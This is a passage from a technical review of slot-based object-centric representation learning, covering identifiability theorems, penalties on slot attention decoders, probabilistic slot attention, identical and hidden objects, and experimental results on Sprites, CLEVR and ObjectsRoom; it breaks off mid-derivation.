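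In the decoder, each pixel has a query vector, computed from its coordinates, and each slot has a key and a value. The better the query of pixel $l$ matches the key of slot $k$, the larger the weight $A_{l,k}$. A softmax makes each pixel's weights sum to one across slots. The pixel's colour is then a nonlinear function of the weighted average of the slots' values. If $A_{l,k}$ were zero, the derivative of pixel $l$ with respect to slot $k$ would also be zero. The first penalty therefore discourages pixels from attending to several slots:

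$$\mathcal L_{\text{interact}}=\mathbb E\sum_l\sum_{j<k}A_{l,j}A_{l,k}.$$

A pixel with attention weights of 0.5 on each of two slots adds 0.25. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 add 0.09, and a pixel with all its attention on one slot adds nothing. The formula resembles the compositional contrast but requires very little extra computation, because it uses attention weights that the network already computes. When the decoder has several layers or attention heads, Brady and colleagues sum the weights across them before taking the products.

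The second penalty limits how much information the slots carry. The theorem requires as many latent dimensions in the model as in the data, but nobody knows that number for real images. Brady and colleagues give the slots more dimensions than they need and use the loss of a variational autoencoder. For each latent dimension, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance instead of a single number, and the decoder receives a random draw from the resulting distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far this distribution is from a fixed reference distribution that is the same for every image. A dimension can only carry information about the image by departing from the reference, which raises the loss. Training therefore tends to empty the dimensions that reconstruction does not need. The full loss is

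$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{interact}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction loss. Both weights were 0.05 when in use.

The attention penalty follows the theorem only loosely. It pushes the decoder towards order 0, whatever the order of the true generator. If the decoder reached order 0, it would be compositional and could not draw reflections. If it falls short, some pixels still attend to several slots, and softmax weights do not have the polynomial form that order 2 requires. In either case, the theorem for $n=2$ does not describe the trained decoder. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty is indirectly linked to higher-order interaction.

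A further gap remains at order 0 because a softmax weight can be tiny but never zero. A small weight does not guarantee a small derivative either, since the derivative also depends on the sizes of the slot's value and of the matrices that produce queries and keys.

The KL term limits the total information in the code, but the theorem also requires each slot to have the right size. In principle, a model could put all the objects into one large slot, though Brady and colleagues did not see this happen. The term also favours statistically independent latent variables, so it is poorly suited to scenes such as kitchens.

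### Results on Sprites and CLEVR6

Brady and colleagues tested the method on Sprites, a set of Spriteworld pictures like those in the 2023 experiments, and on CLEVR6. Objects in Sprites rarely overlap and have no reflections, while those in CLEVR6 cast shadows and reflect one another. The models had five slots of 32 numbers on Sprites and seven slots of 64 on CLEVR6.

The comparison models used a Slot Attention encoder with either the Transformer decoder or a spatial broadcast decoder, which is the standard masked decoder. The table gives scores out of 100, as means and standard deviations over three random seeds. J-ARI measures whether the slot with the most influence on each pixel matches the true object, and JIS measures how completely one slot dominates each pixel.

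| Encoder and decoder | Penalties | Sprites J-ARI | Sprites JIS | CLEVR6 J-ARI | CLEVR6 JIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, spatial broadcast | None | 89.2 ± 1.2 | 91.4 ± 0.6 | 97.0 ± 0.1 | 95.3 ± 0.6 |
| Slot Attention, Transformer | None | 90.1 ± 1.2 | 73.6 ± 1.2 | 95.4 ± 0.8 | 63.1 ± 0.8 |
| Transformer, Transformer | None | 80.5 ± 3.4 | 57.0 ± 6.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 54.8 ± 2.9 |
| Transformer, Transformer | Attention only | 82.8 ± 2.9 | 73.8 ± 3.3 | 79.2 ± 10.4 | 51.6 ± 4.8 |
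| Transformer, Transformer | KL only | 92.6 ± 1.6 | 92.8 ± 0.7 | 96.6 ± 0.3 | 80.3 ± 0.3 |
| Transformer, Transformer | Both | 93.6 ± 0.5 | 95.0 ± 1.7 | 96.5 ± 0.3 | 83.8 ± 1.0 |

On Sprites, the Transformer with both penalties has the highest average on both scores, even though its encoder does not make slots compete for parts of the image. Slots can therefore match objects without Slot Attention. However, the method was not fully unsupervised, because Brady and colleagues chose the models to test by their J-ARI and JIS on validation images, and J-ARI requires the true object masks.

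Most of the improvement comes from the KL term. On CLEVR6, it raises the JIS from 54.8 to 80.3 by itself, and the attention penalty adds 3.5 more points. The KL term lowers the attention penalty's value even when the loss does not include that penalty. Limiting capacity seems to make the model less likely to spread an object over several slots. The proof for compositional generators would suggest a similar effect, because in that proof dividing an object between slots takes extra dimensions.

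The attention penalty alone does worse on CLEVR6 than no penalty. The J-ARI falls from 92.7 to 79.2, with large differences between seeds. The JIS also falls slightly, from 54.8 to 51.6, but this change is within the spread. The penalty therefore did not reduce the number of slots that influence each pixel, which was its immediate purpose. One possible reason is the difference between attention weights and derivatives, but the experiment did not test this.

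Slot Attention with a spatial broadcast decoder still has the highest scores on CLEVR6. It scores slightly higher than the regularised Transformer on J-ARI (97.0 against 96.5) and much higher on JIS (95.3 against 83.8). Part of the JIS difference comes from reflections, which the Transformer draws and the spatial broadcast decoder leaves out. The rest may come from unnecessary interaction in the Transformer. Separating the two would require the JIS of the program that rendered the scenes, which Brady and colleagues do not report.

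## Guarantees from the distribution of slots instead of the decoder

The theorems so far all restrict how slots turn into pixels. Kori and colleagues allow the decoder to combine slots at any pixel, and avoid the impossibility results by assuming a form for the distribution of the slots. In their model, probabilistic slot attention, each slot is a Gaussian distribution rather than a single vector. A known theorem about mixtures of Gaussians then limits how much two models of the same images can differ.

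### Fitting a mixture to one image

A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of bell curves, called components, whose weights add up to one. The standard way to fit one is expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating which component each data point came from and recomputing the components from those estimates.

Probabilistic slot attention does this separately for every image. A network turns the image into $N$ feature vectors, and linear maps turn each vector into a key $k_n$ for matching and a value $v_n$ for content. The $K$ slots start with random means $\mu_k$, variances of one and equal weights $\pi_k=1/K$. Each round has three steps.

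1. Compute how responsible slot $k$ is for feature $n$:
$$A_{nk}=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(k_n;\,W_q\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)}{\sum_{j}\pi_j\,\mathcal N(k_n;\,W_q\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)}.$$
Here $\mathcal N$ is the Gaussian density and $W_q$ a learned matrix.
2. Set each slot's mean to the average of the values, weighted by the slot's responsibilities, and its variance to the weighted average squared distance from that mean.
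3. Set $\pi_k$ to the slot's share of all the features, $\frac1N\sum_n A_{nk}$.

Suppose an image has four scalar features, 0, 1, 5 and 6, which serve as both keys and values, and $W_q$ is the identity. Two slots that start at 1 and 4 move to 0.50 and 5.47 in one round, close to the centres of the two groups. Here the procedure is ordinary EM. With separate keys and values or a learned $W_q$, it only resembles EM, because it uses one set of numbers to match slots to features and averages another to update the slots.

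The weights also show which slots are idle. In one picture of a rendered room, two of the seven slots had weights of 0.62 and 0.33, and the other five had at most 0.02. Kori and colleagues drop every slot whose weight is below a chosen threshold. The number of slots left was wrong by 1.03 on average on CLEVR, where computation fell by up to 41%, and by 0.58 on ObjectsRoom, a set of rendered rooms, where it fell by up to 62%. Since the weight is a slot's share of the features, a threshold that removes idle slots may also remove the slot for a small, distant object.

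### From many mixtures to one

Averaging the mixtures of all $M$ images gives a single mixture with $MK$ components:

$$q(z)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\pi_{ik}\,\mathcal N(z;\hat\mu_{ik},\hat\sigma_{ik}^2).$$

Kori and colleagues use a mixture $q$, which they call the aggregate posterior, as the model's distribution of slots. They compute it after training, so it does not act as a penalty that pushes the slots towards a particular arrangement. The mixture has one component for each slot in each image, so a thousand images with three slots each give 3,000 components. With enough components, it can approximate any distribution.

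The theorem requires the distribution of a whole scene, represented by joining all $K$ slots into one long vector. Because the slots have no fixed order, $K$ Gaussians can be joined in $K!$ ways, so the vector follows a mixture with $K!$ components (six for three slots). The slots vary independently within a component, but objects can still depend on each other across the dataset because every image adds its own components. The assumption therefore allows kitchen scenes in which cups appear with tables.

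### The theorem for variational autoencoders

*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) provides the guarantee for variational autoencoders whose latent variables follow a Gaussian mixture with an unknown number of components. The decoder must be piecewise affine, meaning the latent space divides into regions and the decoder is a linear map plus a constant on each. Networks built from linear layers and ReLU or leaky-ReLU units have this form.

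Under a mild further condition, weak injectivity, the distribution of the images determines the distribution of the latent variables up to an affine map. The proof compares two models that produce the same distribution of images:

1. Find a small patch of images on which both decoders are invertible and affine. An affine map turns a Gaussian mixture into another Gaussian mixture, so on this patch each model describes the images by a Gaussian mixture, and the two descriptions agree.
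2. Two Gaussian mixtures that agree on a small ball agree everywhere, because their formula leaves no freedom to change one of them elsewhere.
3. Undoing one affine map and applying the other therefore turns the first model's latent distribution into the second's.

If the decoder is also continuous and fully injective, the images determine the decoder up to an affine map too.

Both main assumptions are necessary. Without the assumption on the decoder, the impossibility results apply again. If the latent distribution is unrestricted, almost any two injective piecewise affine decoders can produce the same images, given a suitable latent distribution for each.

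The conclusion can't be stronger without further assumptions, because for any invertible affine map $h$, the variables $h(z)$ also follow a Gaussian mixture and the decoder $f\circ h^{-1}$ is also piecewise affine. When Kivva and colleagues trained a mixture model ten times on handwritten digits, the average correlation between the codes of different runs was 0.70 before affine alignment and 0.91 after.

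### The theorem for slots

Theorem 2 of Kori and colleagues has these assumptions:

- The aggregate posterior is an optimal, non-degenerate mixture prior over the slots.
- The joined slots are a sample from a Gaussian mixture.
- The decoder $f$, from slots to images, is piecewise affine and weakly injective.

A decoder is weakly injective if it meets two conditions. First, there must be some image $x_0$ and some distance $\delta>0$ such that every image the decoder can produce within $\delta$ of $x_0$ comes from exactly one setting of the slots. Second, the images that come from infinitely many settings must have measure zero among those the decoder can produce. The function $|x|$ fails the first condition because every positive value comes from two inputs.

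The theorem's conclusion is that if models $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ give the same distribution of images, then for every image $x$

$$f_{\theta_1}^{-1}(x)=P\big(f_{\theta_2}^{-1}(x)\,H+c\big).$$

Each code is a table with one row per slot. The matrix $P$ reorders the rows, while $H$ and $c$ apply the same affine map to each row.

This equivalence is stricter than slot identifiability because the transformation within each slot must be affine. The decoder may also be non-additive, which avoids the computation needed to decode a separate image for every slot, and training does not need the compositional contrast, which is computationally intensive.

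No nonlinear generator exactly satisfies the assumptions of both families of theorems. The decoder-based proofs need a smooth generator, and a function that is both smooth and piecewise affine is affine everywhere.

Theorem 2 also excludes many common decoders. A leaky-ReLU network that takes all the slots together can meet its conditions, but the masked decoder cannot, because it multiplies pictures by softmax weights. Transformers are excluded too, since they also use softmax weights. A decoder that ignores the order of the slots fails because it draws the same image from all $K!$ orderings of $K$ different slots, and so is not weakly injective. Kori and colleagues acknowledge that such a decoder is technically not invertible and leave an extension to future work.

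### Does the affine map keep slots apart?

The theorem of Kivva and colleagues determines the whole code up to an affine map, which can mix slots, for example by replacing two balls' heights with their sum and difference. Kori and colleagues derive an affine map $h$ of the joined slots and then conclude that the slots are determined up to order and an affine map of each. Their proof has no step that prevents $h$ from mixing slots.

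The stated assumptions do not prevent it either. Suppose two balls each have a height and a hue, and compare these codes:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Left ball's height, left ball's hue | Right ball's height, right ball's hue |
| Exchanged code | Left ball's height, right ball's hue | Right ball's height, left ball's hue |

In probabilistic slot attention, the numbers within a slot vary independently around their means. Exchanging the hues between slots therefore leaves the slots as independent Gaussians, and the joined vector still follows a mixture of the required form. The second decoder exchanges the hues back and then applies the first decoder, so it is piecewise affine and weakly injective whenever the first one is. Both models produce the same images and satisfy every assumption. But for a high red ball and a low blue one, the second model's slots describe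 a high blue ball and a low red one. Reordering the slots and applying an affine map within each slot cannot turn one code into the other.

The problem also arises with three or more slots if their Gaussians all have the same spherical variance. Replacing each slot with twice the average of all the slots, minus the slot itself, is a reflection, so the new slots are still independent spherical Gaussians, but each one depends on every object.

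*LinSlot* (Gandhi, Giri and colleagues, 2026) later applies the same theorem with a condition against mixing. It divides each slot into blocks for attributes such as colour and shape, and gives each block its own Gaussian mixture. Gandhi and colleagues note that the theorem could allow values to move between blocks. A block assembled from parts of two others would need as many components as the product of their component counts, so they require that no block's count equal such a product. Six colours, three shapes and two sizes would violate this condition, because 3 × 2 = 6. The result takes the slots as given, so it does not rule out mixing between objects.

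A compositional decoder would rule out the exchanged code, because drawing the left ball takes its height from one slot and its hue from the other. Combining the two kinds of assumption might therefore give both separate slots and affine relabelling. Kori and colleagues suggest combining them for practical reasons, but a proof would have to reconcile smooth generators with piecewise affine ones.

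### Agreement between models or recovery of objects

Even without this gap, it would be unclear whether the theorem is about true objects. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that earlier work often treats as one. A model is statistically identifiable if all its optimal training runs give the same representation, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if those runs all recover a particular hidden part of the process that generated the data.

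Much of what Kori and colleagues write supports the statistical reading. Their equivalence relates two sets of model parameters and doesn't involve a true generator. The mixture in their first lemma consists of Gaussians produced by the trained model. They describe the aggregate posterior as "empirically stable across runs" and explain in brackets that this means identifiable. On CLEVR and ObjectsRoom, their scores compare runs with different random seeds.

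The structural reading also has support. Kori and colleagues present their result as a guarantee of correctness, and their appendix repeats the definition of slot identifiability, which refers to a true generator and true slots. The other reading also implies the structural one if the process that generated the images is itself a piecewise affine, weakly injective function of slots that follow a Gaussian mixture. That process then counts as one of the two models in the theorem, so a trained model with the same distribution of images must agree with it. Kivva and colleagues saw this in 50 small simulations of such processes, where the true parameters always gave the best fit.

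The structural reading is therefore correct only if the process that generated the data belongs to the model's class, and the lemmas about the trained model give no evidence that it does. For example, a Gaussian mixture gives some probability to every height of a ball, although the ball's height in a picture is bounded. Kivva and colleagues warn that their assumptions describe the networks people train and may not hold for the data. Nelson and colleagues need only a condition on the model to prove that different runs agree, but to prove that the model recovers the truth, they also impose a similar condition on the process that generated the data.

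Theorem 2 is best read as a result about agreement. Because of the gap above, it establishes agreement only up to an affine map of the whole code.

The agreement is also fragile, because it requires exactly equal distributions of images. Gaussian mixtures with piecewise affine decoders can approximate the correct code as closely as one likes. They can do the same for the curved code from the first section, which mixed the heights of two balls without changing their distribution. The class therefore contains pairs of models whose image distributions are almost equal but whose codes are not close to affine maps of each other. Kivva and colleagues leave open how robust their result is and how much data it needs. Nelson and colleagues allow a small error in their definition, but they bound it by how much the decoder stretches or shrinks distances, which again restricts the decoder.

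### Experiments on agreement

Kori and colleagues' first experiment used points in a plane, with five round clusters standing for five types of object. Each of the 1,000 observations contained 128 points from each of three clusters. Across five runs, the aggregate posterior had the same clusters, but they were rotated, shifted, skewed or flipped, as an affine equivalence allows.

The SMCC score measures agreement between two runs by matching their slots, fitting an affine map and averaging the correlations. SMCC was 0.93 ± 0.04, while $R^2$ was 0.50 ± 0.08. These two numbers are hard to reconcile, since a least-squares fit with a correlation of 0.93 has an $R^2$ of about 0.86.

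The next table gives agreement between runs on images. A slotwise decoder draws one picture per slot and combines the pictures, while a joint decoder processes all the slots together.

| Model | Decoder | CLEVR SMCC | CLEVR $R^2$ | ObjectsRoom SMCC | ObjectsRoom $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Slotwise | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| MONet | Slotwise | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
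| Slot Attention | Slotwise | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Slot Attention | Joint | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Probabilistic, no separate keys or values | Slotwise | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probabilistic, keys and values | Slotwise | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Probabilistic, keys and values | Joint | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The joint decoder is the most direct test of the theorem, because it is piecewise affine and lacks the advantage of drawing each slot separately. Replacing Slot Attention with the probabilistic version raised its SMCC from 0.23 to 0.56 on CLEVR. On ObjectsRoom, its SMCC went from 0.48 to 0.44, a difference within the error bars. A Transformer decoder, which the theorem does not cover, had the highest score on CLEVR, 0.73.

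In the Spriteworld experiment, the only one that compared image slots with true latent values, probabilistic models with joint decoders kept relatively high scores although their compositional contrast did not fall much. Kori and colleagues take this as support for their theorem. The slotwise versions reached lower contrast and lower reconstruction error than the other methods, so the decoder's structure still seems to help.

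They also tested how repeatable the scores are by evaluating one fixed model ten times. The SIS, which used new probes each time, averaged 35.3 out of 100 with a spread of 6.5, while the SMCC averaged 77.8 with a spread of 0.4. The SMCC is far more repeatable, but when it is computed between runs, it can be high even if their slots are wrong in the same way.

### What the encoder contributes

The structured encoder had a clearer effect on how the models grouped pixels. With joint decoders, the probabilistic version raised the FG-ARI from 0.62 to 0.84 on CLEVR and from 0.41 to 0.78 on ObjectsRoom. The outlines on ObjectsRoom improved greatly, but agreement between runs did not. With slotwise decoders, the probabilistic version grouped pixels about as well as ordinary Slot Attention (0.95 against 0.96 on CLEVR).

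On photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, the models reconstructed features from DINO, a pretrained vision network, instead of pixels. Overlap with individual objects was 0.389 for the probabilistic version and 0.384 for Slot Attention, a difference smaller than the error bar of 0.009. Overlap with object classes was 0.422 for the probabilistic version and 0.397 for Slot Attention.

Competition between slots may explain much of this grouping. *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics* (2026) studies a version of Slot Attention that has no learned parameters and is closely related to soft k-means clustering. On Pascal VOC, this version segmented and reconstructed images nearly as well as the full module. But a stronger probabilistic structure does not always improve grouping. In *Meta-probabilistic Modeling* (2026), which trains a two-level model similar to Slot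 Attention, the grouping score fell sharply as the regularisation became stronger.

An encoder that builds each slot from one group of features could also make exchanged hues unlikely, if each feature describes only its own part of the image. But convolutional networks and Transformers can carry information between parts of an image, and none of the assumptions of Theorem 2 limits this. A theorem that used the encoder in this way would need such a limit.

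Other work builds on the mixtures. *AXIOM* (2025), an agent that learns to play games, fits a Gaussian mixture to the features of its slots to sort them into object types, and applies what it learns about one object's motion to others of the same type. *Identifiable Object Representations under Spatial Ambiguities* (Kori, Toni and Glocker, 2025) extends the probabilistic approach to several views of one scene.

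## Invertibility: identical objects, hidden objects and spare capacity

The decoder-based theorems assume that every image comes from exactly one setting of the latent variables, and that the model has as many latent dimensions as the data. Ordinary scenes often violate the first assumption, because swapping two identical balls leaves the image unchanged, and a ball hidden behind a box could be anywhere behind it. The second is hard to satisfy because nobody knows how many latent dimensions are needed to describe the objects in a photograph.

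### Identical objects

Most slot models use the same decoder for every slot. If the true generator also treats all slots alike, exchanging the contents of two slots leaves the image unchanged:

$$f(z_1,z_2)=f(z_2,z_1).$$

So $f$ is not one-to-one, even when the objects look different. With a red ball and a blue ball this hardly matters, because we can always list the red one first. We can sort identical balls only by something like position, which works only if one ball always stays to the left of the other, as in the earlier examples.

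Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023), in *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning*, explain why sorting fails when the balls can move freely. Their example uses four balls, but two are enough. If identical balls start at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and the picture slowly turns through 180 degrees, each ball ends where the other began, so the last image is the same as the first. If slot 1 follows its ball smoothly, it starts at $(1,0)$ and ends at $(-1,0)$. But an encoder must give the same image the same code, so the slots have to swap balls abruptly at some point in the turn. The theorems require a continuous encoder, which cannot make that jump.

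A continuous code does exist, but it mixes the balls. Treat the two positions as complex numbers $w_1$ and $w_2$, and store

$$s=w_1+w_2,\qquad p=w_1w_2.$$

Neither $s$ nor $p$ changes when the balls trade places, and the positions are the two solutions of $t^2-st+p=0$, so the code loses only their order. It uses four real numbers, as many as two points in a plane need. During the turn, $s$ stays at 0 while $p$ travels once around a circle and returns to −1. So if the balls can circle each other, a model can have a continuous encoder or one ball per slot, but not both.

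Brady and colleagues expected in 2023 that their theorem could be adapted to generators that ignore the order of the slots, but left this for future work. The structure of their proof supports this expectation. The rank argument applies to one scene at a time, and $f$ is still invertible near a scene with two separate balls. The only step that fails is the last one, which shows that the matching between true and inferred slots is the same in every scene. One would therefore expect a weaker guarantee, in which each slot holds one object in every image but the order of the slots can change between images.

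That is harmless for a single picture, but not for a system that has to track an object. *Visuomotor Control in Multi-Object Scenes Using Object-Aware Representations* (2022) reports that Slot Attention located objects well in scenes with four blocks, averaging 95.1 out of 100. The model did poorly on two yellow and two green objects of similar shape, because the slots swapped between the look-alikes.

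### Learning from pairs of images

Mansouri and colleagues want to recover each property of each object separately, which is more than slot identifiability asks for. They start from a method that Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio published in 2022. It uses pairs of images, $x$ and $x'$, taken before and after a change $\delta$ to a single latent variable, and trains the encoder so that

$$\hat g(x)+\delta\approx\hat g(x').$$

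If the generator is one-to-one, the pairs include changes to every latent variable, and some smoothness conditions hold, the method recovers each variable up to order, scale and an added constant. A code that stores the sum and difference of two balls' heights fails the test, because moving one ball changes both numbers instead of one.

With interchangeable objects the method breaks down, since the encoder may list the objects in a different order in the second image. Mansouri and colleagues therefore use SA-MESH, a variant of Slot Attention that can make the necessary jumps, and add a small network $p$ that maps each slot to a short list of properties. Their loss combines the reconstruction error with

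$$\min_{i,j}\ \lVert p(s'_j)-(p(s_i)+\delta)\rVert^2,$$

where $s_i$ are the slots of the first image and $s'_j$ those of the second. The minimum picks out the object that changed. Suppose two balls have heights 0.2 and 0.8, the lower one rises by 0.1, and the slots come out in the opposite order the second time:

| | Second image, slot 1 (0.8) | Second image, slot 2 (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| First image, slot 1 (0.2 + 0.1) | 0.25 | 0 |
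| First image, slot 2 (0.8 + 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The smallest entry correctly pairs slot 1 of the first image with slot 2 of the second.

Because every slot goes through the same network, a change to one ball improves the description of all of them. The older method would need 20 independent kinds of change for four objects with five properties each, but this one needs only five. The proof of this saving assumes that the scene is already divided into objects and that each object has a visible identity, such as its own colour, which makes the generator one-to-one again. Mansouri and colleagues rely on the theorems of Brady and Lachapelle for the division itself. Those theorems assume invertibility, so only experiments support the method for identical objects.

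The experiments used images of two, three or four two-dimensional shapes. The table gives the mean correlation between the inferred and true values of five properties: horizontal position, vertical position, colour, size and rotation.

| Model | Position only (2 / 3 / 4 objects) | Five properties (2 / 3 / 4 objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Slots, image pairs and matching | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.93 / 0.94 |
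| Ordinary network, each object marked | 0.96 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.89 / 0.90 |
| Ordinary network, objects unmarked | 0.40 / 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.58 / 0.42 / 0.27 |
| Slots trained on reconstruction alone | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.85 / 0.84 |

The ordinary network received the same kind of image pairs and worked well as long as a unique colour or shape marked each object. Without the marks it collapsed. (Mansouri and colleagues say that its score cannot exceed one divided by the number of objects, but the five-property scores are slightly above that.)

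The last row, whose slots were learned without pairs, matters most for slot identifiability. Principal component analysis showed that the main directions of variation in these slots already matched the positions. A linear regression trained on the true values recovered all the properties from these slots with a score of 1.0, so the pairs mainly helped to separate the properties within an object. None of these scores shows whether a slot also describes a second object.

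The model needs no true values, and in these experiments it did not receive $\delta$ either, only the information that one property of one object had changed. The image pairs are harder to obtain, because both images must show the same scene and differ in exactly one property, and such pairs are needed for every property. A robot that nudges one block at a time could collect them for position, but hardly for colour or size. In ordinary video, several things usually change at once.

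### Hidden objects

When a box completely covers a ball, no pixel depends on the ball, so its columns in the Jacobian are zero. The hidden ball leaves infinitely many possible answers, compared with two for a pair of identical balls. The encoder has to put something in the ball's slot, and the reconstruction loss is the same whatever it puts there.

The mixture theorem from the previous section can still apply when the box hides the ball. It requires weak injectivity, which allows an image to come from infinitely many settings if such images have measure zero among all possible images. Images with a hidden ball meet this condition however often they occur, because only the box can change them and they therefore vary in fewer ways than images that show the ball. The theorem then makes it possible to determine how the ball's position is distributed over the whole data set, much as one can work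 out a bell curve after seeing only one side of it, but not where the ball is in an image that hides it.

Another camera might see the ball. In *Identifiable Object Representations under Spatial Ambiguities* (2025), Kori and colleagues extend probabilistic slot attention to several views of one scene. Their model, VISA, estimates a transformation for each view and undoes it, so that the slots from all views share a common frame. It then matches the slots across views and averages them:

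$$c_k=\frac{\sum_v \pi_k^v\,s_k^v}{\sum_v \pi_k^v}.$$

Here $s_k^v$ is slot $k$ as seen from view $v$, and $\pi_k^v$ is the slot's weight in that view. If an object is hidden in one view, its slot's weight there should be near zero, so that view adds almost nothing to the slot's average.

The model does not need to know where the cameras are. The theory does need the following:

- Every object must be visible in at least one of the views. Kori and colleagues call this viewpoint sufficiency.
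- The decoder must be piecewise affine and weakly injective once the view is fixed.
- The matching must pair up slots that describe the same object.

Kori and colleagues state that, under these conditions, models trained on different sets of cameras agree up to slot order and an affine map. The proof builds on their 2024 argument and has the same gap, so it does not rule out an affine map that mixes slots. A companion theorem compares two models trained on the same cameras and does not require viewpoint sufficiency. It does not guarantee recovery of an object that no camera saw, because both models can omit the object and still agree perfectly.

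A view can also show an object without determining its shape. Kori and colleagues give the example of an object that could pass for a cube from two cameras and turns out to be a pyramid from the third. All three views satisfy viewpoint sufficiency for that object, but only the third settles its shape. The average doesn't account for this, because $\pi_k^v$ reflects how much of the image a slot covers, not how informative the view is.

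The experiments measure agreement between training runs, not recovery of true latent values. On CLEVR-MV, a version of CLEVR with several views, VISA scored 0.67. Two other multi-view methods scored 0.61 and 0.63, while Slot Attention and its probabilistic version, which see one view at a time, scored 0.47 and 0.49. Most of the gain seems to come from the extra views. Kori and colleagues also rendered a more complex dataset of 72,000 scenes with five fixed cameras. With the same type of decoder, VISA scored 0.52 for agreement and the single-view probabilistic model scored 0.38, although VISA's masks were no better (an overlap of 0.28 against 0.30). VISA's agreement was still 0.51 when tested on three cameras, only one of which it had seen in training. Kori and colleagues acknowledge that viewpoint sufficiency is a strong assumption.

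### Room for a copy

Now suppose the image does determine everything, but the slots are larger than they need to be. As in the earlier leaking-code example, let slot 1 hold the heights of both balls, $(a,b)=(z_1,z_2)$, while the decoder draws the left ball from $a$ alone. Slot 2 holds $z_2$ and a zero. The reconstruction error and the compositional contrast are both zero, which would prove the slots correct if their dimensions matched the true ones.

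The proof goes wrong at its last use of the chain rule. Take a pixel on the left ball's edge whose brightness changes at a rate of 6 with the ball's height. It does not respond to the right ball, so

$$0=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\partial a/\partial z_2\\ \partial b/\partial z_2\end{pmatrix}=6\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial z_2}.$$

This forces $a$ to be independent of the right ball and puts no restriction on $b$.

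Checking for numbers that the decoder ignores can miss such copies. For example, let slot 1 hold $a=z_1+z_2$ and $b=z_2$, and let the decoder draw the left ball at height $a-b$. For heights 0.2 and 0.8, the slot holds 1.0 and 0.8, and the ball correctly appears at 0.2. The pixel now responds to both numbers, at rates of 6 and −6, but the slot still contains the right ball's height. The rank reveals the copy: all the left ball's pixels respond to $a$ and $b$ in the same proportion, so the slot's two columns have rank 1.

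Making every slot exactly the right size would remove the room for copies, but this is often impossible. Objects in a photograph differ in how many numbers are needed to describe them, while all slots usually have the same size. Even a single property can require more numbers than its dimension. Hue is one-dimensional, but it runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red, so no continuous code can store it in one number without giving two hues the same value. Two numbers are enough if they are, for instance, the coordinates of a point on a circle, but the point's distance from the centre is then free and could encode the height of another ball.

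### Evidence of leakage

The image models that Brady and colleagues examined in 2023 showed signs of such leakage. Each slot had 16 numbers to describe an object with five properties. Correlations between objects cannot explain the leakage, because the properties were independent. But all the models used the same slot size, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the leakage would disappear with smaller slots.

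In practice, a penalty on capacity substitutes for knowing the right size. Brady and colleagues argued in 2024 that larger slots help models scale, and they relied on the KL term instead of a fixed size. In principle, this discourages both copies described above. Storing the right ball's height a second time raises the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

It is less certain whether the KL term removes copies in practice. Adding it raised the Jacobian Interaction Score, but that score cannot detect such copies. Testing this would require training the same model with and without the KL term and comparing how well a probe predicts the second-best object from each slot.

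### Unused and duplicate slots

Whole slots can also be unneeded, as when a model with four slots encodes a picture of two objects. If the decoder ignores an unneeded slot, that slot can contain anything, including a copy of an object that another slot represents.

A surplus slot can also encode part of an object. Suppose an image shows one ball, and two slots each hold its height. The decoder draws the upper half of the ball from slot 1 and the lower half from slot 2. This decoder is compositional and reconstructs the ball perfectly. The proof for compositional generators rules out such a split only when the model has too few numbers to represent it, and here the surplus slot adds the numbers needed.

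*When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) merges duplicate slots. Slot Attention gives each slot a map of the image regions it attends to. The method finds the two slots whose maps overlap most, replaces them with an average weighted by each slot's total attention, and adds their maps together. It repeats this until no overlap exceeds a threshold. Merging begins only after the slots have stabilised in training.

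They added merging to DINOSAUR, a slot model that reconstructs features from a pretrained vision network, and measured how well its masks overlapped with individual objects:

| | Pascal VOC photographs | MOVi-C rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No merging | 44.0 | 42.4 |
| Merging after training only | 46.0 | 44.5 |
| Merging during training | 47.8 | 48.4 |

The larger gain from merging during training makes sense, because the average of two slots is useful only if the decoder can decode it. On MOVi-E, where the models start with 25 slots, merging doubled the FG-ARI from 32 to 64. But Chatzisavvas and colleagues leave FG-ARI out of their main comparisons because it favours models that lump objects together.

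Comparing attention maps is a sensible way to decide which slots to merge when a scene contains identical objects. Two identical balls in different places have separate maps, so their slots aren't merged, whereas a rule that merged slots with similar contents might delete one of the balls. But merging doesn't remove copies inside a slot, because the remaining slots are as large as before.

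## Occlusion, shadows, reflections and transparency

A fully hidden object leaves no trace in the image, so no model can recover its position from that image. A partly hidden object is still visible, and the generator may well be invertible. But the partly hidden object and the one in front of it affect some of the same pixels, and the decoder-based theorems limit how they may do so.

### A soft edge in front of another object

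Take a pixel near the edge of object 1, which stands in front of object 2. The value of the pixel is

$$f(z_1,z_2)=m(z_1)\,a(z_1)+\big(1-m(z_1)\big)\,b(z_2).$$

$z_1$ is the position of object 1's edge, $m$ is the share of the pixel that object 1 covers, and $a$ and $b$ are the brightnesses of the two objects. The edge is soft, so $m$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The results below are derived from the definitions in the earlier sections and are not a published theorem.

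The first derivatives are

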